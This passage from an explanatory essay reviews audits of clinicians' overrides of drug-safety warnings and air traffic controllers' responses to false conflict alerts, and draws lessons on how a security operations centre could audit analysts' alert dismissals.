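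Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an officer dismissed an alarm that was real. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft and reported it. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack. Tyler, like Petrov, had a plausible innocent explanation for an alarm from a new system. If the aircraft had been the American bombers, his decision would have been correct and almost nobody would have heard of it.

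## Audited overrides in hospitals and air traffic control

When a doctor orders a drug that could harm a patient, prescribing software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. The software logs each choice. The patient's chart shows what the doctor could have known at the time and often what happened afterwards. Reviewers can use these records to judge hundreds of ordinary overrides, including uneventful ones of the kind missing from breach reports and accounts of famous false alarms. In four audits, reviewers judged between 53% and 82% of overrides appropriate.

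### How hospitals audit an override

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston audited warnings from six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Specialists agreed on criteria for each type of warning, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Two pharmacists then separately judged 2,448 overrides. They agreed on 92% of them and settled the rest by discussion or with help from a physician.

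*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) studied three years of warnings at a large teaching hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions in primary care. The fourth audit covered outpatients.

| Setting | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 53% of 157,483 | 53% |
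| Primary care, interactions only | 60% of 24,849 | 68% |
| Inpatients | 73% | About 60% |
| Intensive care | 88.5% of 24,231 | 82% |

The intensive care units had both the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides, so a high override rate isn't by itself a sign of carelessness. The settings aren't strictly comparable, partly because the primary care reviewers sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode the most warnings.

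The reviewers in these audits judged only overrides, so the audits don't show how many of the accepted warnings were valid. But the outpatient figures give a lower limit for the share of valid warnings that prescribers dismissed. Prescribers accepted about 75,000 warnings and, if 47% of the overrides were inappropriate, wrongly dismissed about 39,000. Even if every accepted warning was valid, they dismissed about 34% of the valid ones. This estimate is rough because the reviewers read only 600 of the overrides.

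### Why one overall rate is misleading

Nanji's team found enormous differences between types of warning.

| What the warning was about | Inpatient overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| A drug that duplicates another | 98% |
| The patient's recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| A drug the hospital prefers to replace with another | 82.5% |
| A drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26% |
| A drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 2% |

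The overall figure of about 60% describes none of these types well. A hospital could safely remove many duplicate warnings, but removing kidney warnings at the same rate would have hidden many that prescribers should have followed.

Allergy warnings give similar results elsewhere. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 of them and found that prescribers overrode about four in five. Reviewers judged over 96% of those overrides appropriate. Many allergy records are out of date or too broad. In the Boston intensive care units, for example, paracetamol often triggered a warning because the patient had once reacted to a pill that combined it with another drug.

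Results for kidney warnings, however, depend on how the hospital has set them up. TechTarget reported that reviewers in a later audit at Brigham and Women's Hospital judged 90.5% of overrides of kidney-related dose warnings appropriate. By then the hospital had replaced its own software, in which staff had carefully tailored the kidney warnings, with a commercial product that produced about five times as many alerts. Half of the overridden kidney warnings in the intensive care audit concerned routine salts such as potassium and magnesium, which the old system had not flagged.

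The 90.5% figure also shows why the accuracy of dismissals is a poor measure. Prescribers overrode all 37,100 dose warnings, including the roughly one in eight that reviewers considered valid, so they made the same decisions as someone who never read the warnings.

Warnings about drugs that are dangerous for older patients had the opposite pattern in intensive care. Prescribers overrode only 2.3% of these warnings, but reviewers judged 86% of those overrides inappropriate. A SOC that audited only its dismissed alerts could mistakenly praise analysts who dismiss everything or criticise analysts who dismiss almost nothing.

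Prescribers' stated reasons were not always reliable either. One hospital let them give "inaccurate warning" as a reason for an override. When they gave this reason, reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides of allergy warnings but with none of 15 overrides of interaction warnings.

### Overrides and harm

In the Boston audit, patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. Injuries that the drug caused or might have caused followed 56 of these, and four were definitely due to the drug. The injury rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Appropriate overrides were so much more common that, based on these rates, they preceded roughly three-quarters of the injuries. Auditors who counted only bad outcomes would therefore blame many people who had decided well.

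The sixfold difference may exaggerate the effect of a bad override. Most of the serious events were abnormal heart readings, and the criteria for an appropriate override took account of the patient's earlier readings. Patients whose earlier readings were abnormal were probably more likely both to have their doctor's override judged inappropriate and to have another abnormal reading.

Drug interactions rarely harm patients. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, by Baysari, Li and colleagues, compared two Australian hospitals that introduced interaction warnings with three that did not. Of 37,229 potential interactions, 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient, and the warnings made no significant difference to harm. *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024), which seems to draw on the same project, reports that 70% of 1,186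 admissions involved a potential interaction and 0.9% involved actual harm.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies covering 43,413 patients. Warnings had a modest effect on prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with warnings, but the true effect could be anywhere from 44% lower to 34% higher. The warnings may therefore prevent some harm, but many overrides that reviewers call inappropriate probably cause none.

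### Problems that raise no warning

An audit at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany also shows what people find when the software gives no warning. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, examined 1,799 warnings about 160 patients. Pairs of pharmacists judged 647 of the warnings, mostly those the software rated severe.

| Pharmacists' judgement | Warnings |
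|---|---|
| Correct and relevant to this patient | 105 (16%) |
| Correct but not relevant to this patient | 430 (66%) |
| Incorrect or unsupported by evidence | 112 (17%) |

The middle row is the medical equivalent of a benign trigger. Candesartan and spironolactone, for example, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, so a warning about them is correct. If the patient's potassium is normal, the pharmacists counted the warning as irrelevant. (Bauer and colleagues also give a figure of 5.8% for relevant warnings, but that treats the 1,152 warnings nobody judged as irrelevant.)

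Pharmacists also reviewed patients' medication independently of the warnings, much as threat hunters look for intrusions that no alert has flagged. In total, they recommended 244 changes, 158 of them (65%) for problems they had found without the software. Physicians accepted 92% of all the recommendations.

The hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check to limit the number of warnings, so the lack of a warning was sometimes deliberate. The audit also can't show how many problems both the software and the pharmacists missed. But it shows that specialists can find many problems the software doesn't flag if they have time to examine each case. A hospital ward has few enough patients for this, but a SOC could not examine a million events a day in the same way.

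### Repeated warnings matter more than the number of patients

People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", a term that could mean several things. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations: overload, in which people have too much to sort through, and desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to the same warning over time.

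They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data included 1.27 million reminders about matters such as overdue vaccines and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A repeat meant that the same clinician received the same alert about the same patient within a year. For reminders, the results after adjusting for other factors were:

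| Difference between clinicians | Likelihood of accepting a reminder |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up five percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more patient visits a year | No clear difference |

If a clinician accepted 20% of reminders, for example, one more reminder per visit would correspond to accepting about 14%. Seeing more patients made no clear difference, although a yearly patient total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was at any given moment.

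The evidence on drug warnings is weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so there was little room for the acceptance rate to fall. The estimated effect of repetition was similar, but it could have been due to chance.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, about flu vaccines, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

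Repetition may not have caused all the difference in acceptance. When a clinician gives an overdue vaccine, the reminder should not return, but if the clinician overrides it, it may appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore see more repeats even if repetition had no effect on them. Rejecting the same warning again can also be sensible if nothing about the patient has changed. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

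Once clinicians had overridden a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. A SOC analyst who has dismissed an alert about a backup program may likewise dismiss the next 20, and could then miss a later one that has a different cause. The SOC could group repeats into one case and show it to the analyst again when something changes, such as the account that runs the program. It shouldn't delete the repeats, because repetition can be evidence of an attack.

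### False alerts in air traffic control

The Conflict Alert system warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may be about to come too close. Several earlier experiments suggested that frequent false alarms make people respond less. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this "cry wolf" effect in real radar records of 495 alerts, 45% of which were false.

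The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), uses data from five facilities. The false-alert rate ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

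A likely reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert to discover a conflict. They watch the aircraft on radar throughout, so they can often see two paths converging and can check an alert quickly. Wickens and colleagues found some support for this, as controllers relied more on the system to warn them when a conflict was harder to visualise, but were also less likely to comply when it did. Nobody tested controllers without a display, though, so the display's effect is inferred.

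The study is also a limited guide to systems with more nuisance alerts. It included only about 270 true alerts, and its five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for flights between airports were nuisances. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may come to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

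Tang, Robinson and Denery report in *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace* that facilities often switch off or weaken Conflict Alert in areas where false alerts are most frequent. Like an exclusion in a detection rule, this removes false alerts, along with any true ones, before anyone can override them.

SOC analysts rarely have anything like an air traffic controller's radar display. They usually learn of suspicious activity from the alert itself and then have to search for evidence. A screen that showed the account's usual logins, the machine's owner and any approved scans would make the alert easier to check, though it still wouldn't show every intruder on the network.

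### Removing low-value warnings

The best evidence for showing fewer warnings comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. Researchers limited drug interaction warnings to combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients, and the units adopted the change at different times, in random order. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave high-risk combinations 12% less often (margin of error 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that patients had shorter stays in intensive care, and that staff monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable.

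Only five of the nine units had interaction warnings before the trial. The other four gained them, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing good warnings rather than removing bad ones. The main outcome was the use of risky combinations, not injuries.

A lower override rate is much weaker evidence of improvement. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant warnings. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists responded to the remaining warnings exactly as before. If they overrode 93 of 100 warnings and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

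Hospitals can also vary how strongly a warning interrupts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% that triggered a warning and 1% that triggered a reminder. Mandatory alerts change what people do, but they give people little opportunity to override a mistaken alert.

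A specialist can also check overrides soon afterwards. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 very severe interaction warnings. Pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Prescribers therefore accepted a change after about 25 of every 1,000 overrides reviewed.

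### What carries over to security

A SOC could copy the hospitals' method by writing criteria for each type of alert, having two people independently judge a sample of decisions, and reporting the results by type. The sample should include escalated alerts as well as dismissed ones.

But the SOC would find far fewer mistakes than the hospitals did. Reviewers judged about 280 of 600 outpatient overrides inappropriate. In the worked example, where analysts miss a tenth of the attacks they see, 600 dismissed alerts would contain 0.4 attacks on average. A SOC would learn more by asking whether the analyst had checked the evidence needed to dismiss each alert. Medical reviewers do something similar when they judge an override by the patient's circumstances rather than by whether harm followed.

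A doctor who overrides an alert may agree that the drug is risky but prescribe it because the alternatives are worse. In intensive care, the most common reason prescribers recorded for an override was "Will monitor". A security analyst who closes an alert, by contrast, is usually judging that no attack has occurred, and seldom has a reason to accept a real attack. Analysts could still adopt monitoring by watching an account more closely for a day after closing a doubtful alert.

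Doctors can often check a warning in seconds because the patient's potassium level or previous prescriptions are in the chart. A security analyst may need many minutes to gather the evidence, so the hospital figures may be too optimistic for a SOC whose analysts lack that time.

A hospital can retire a warning about a harmless drug combination based largely on past records, because the combination doesn't become more dangerous when the warning stops. But if a SOC stops alerting on a certain kind of login, an intruder who finds out can start to use it. The SOC therefore also has to consider how an attacker could exploit the gap and retest the rule as attacks change.
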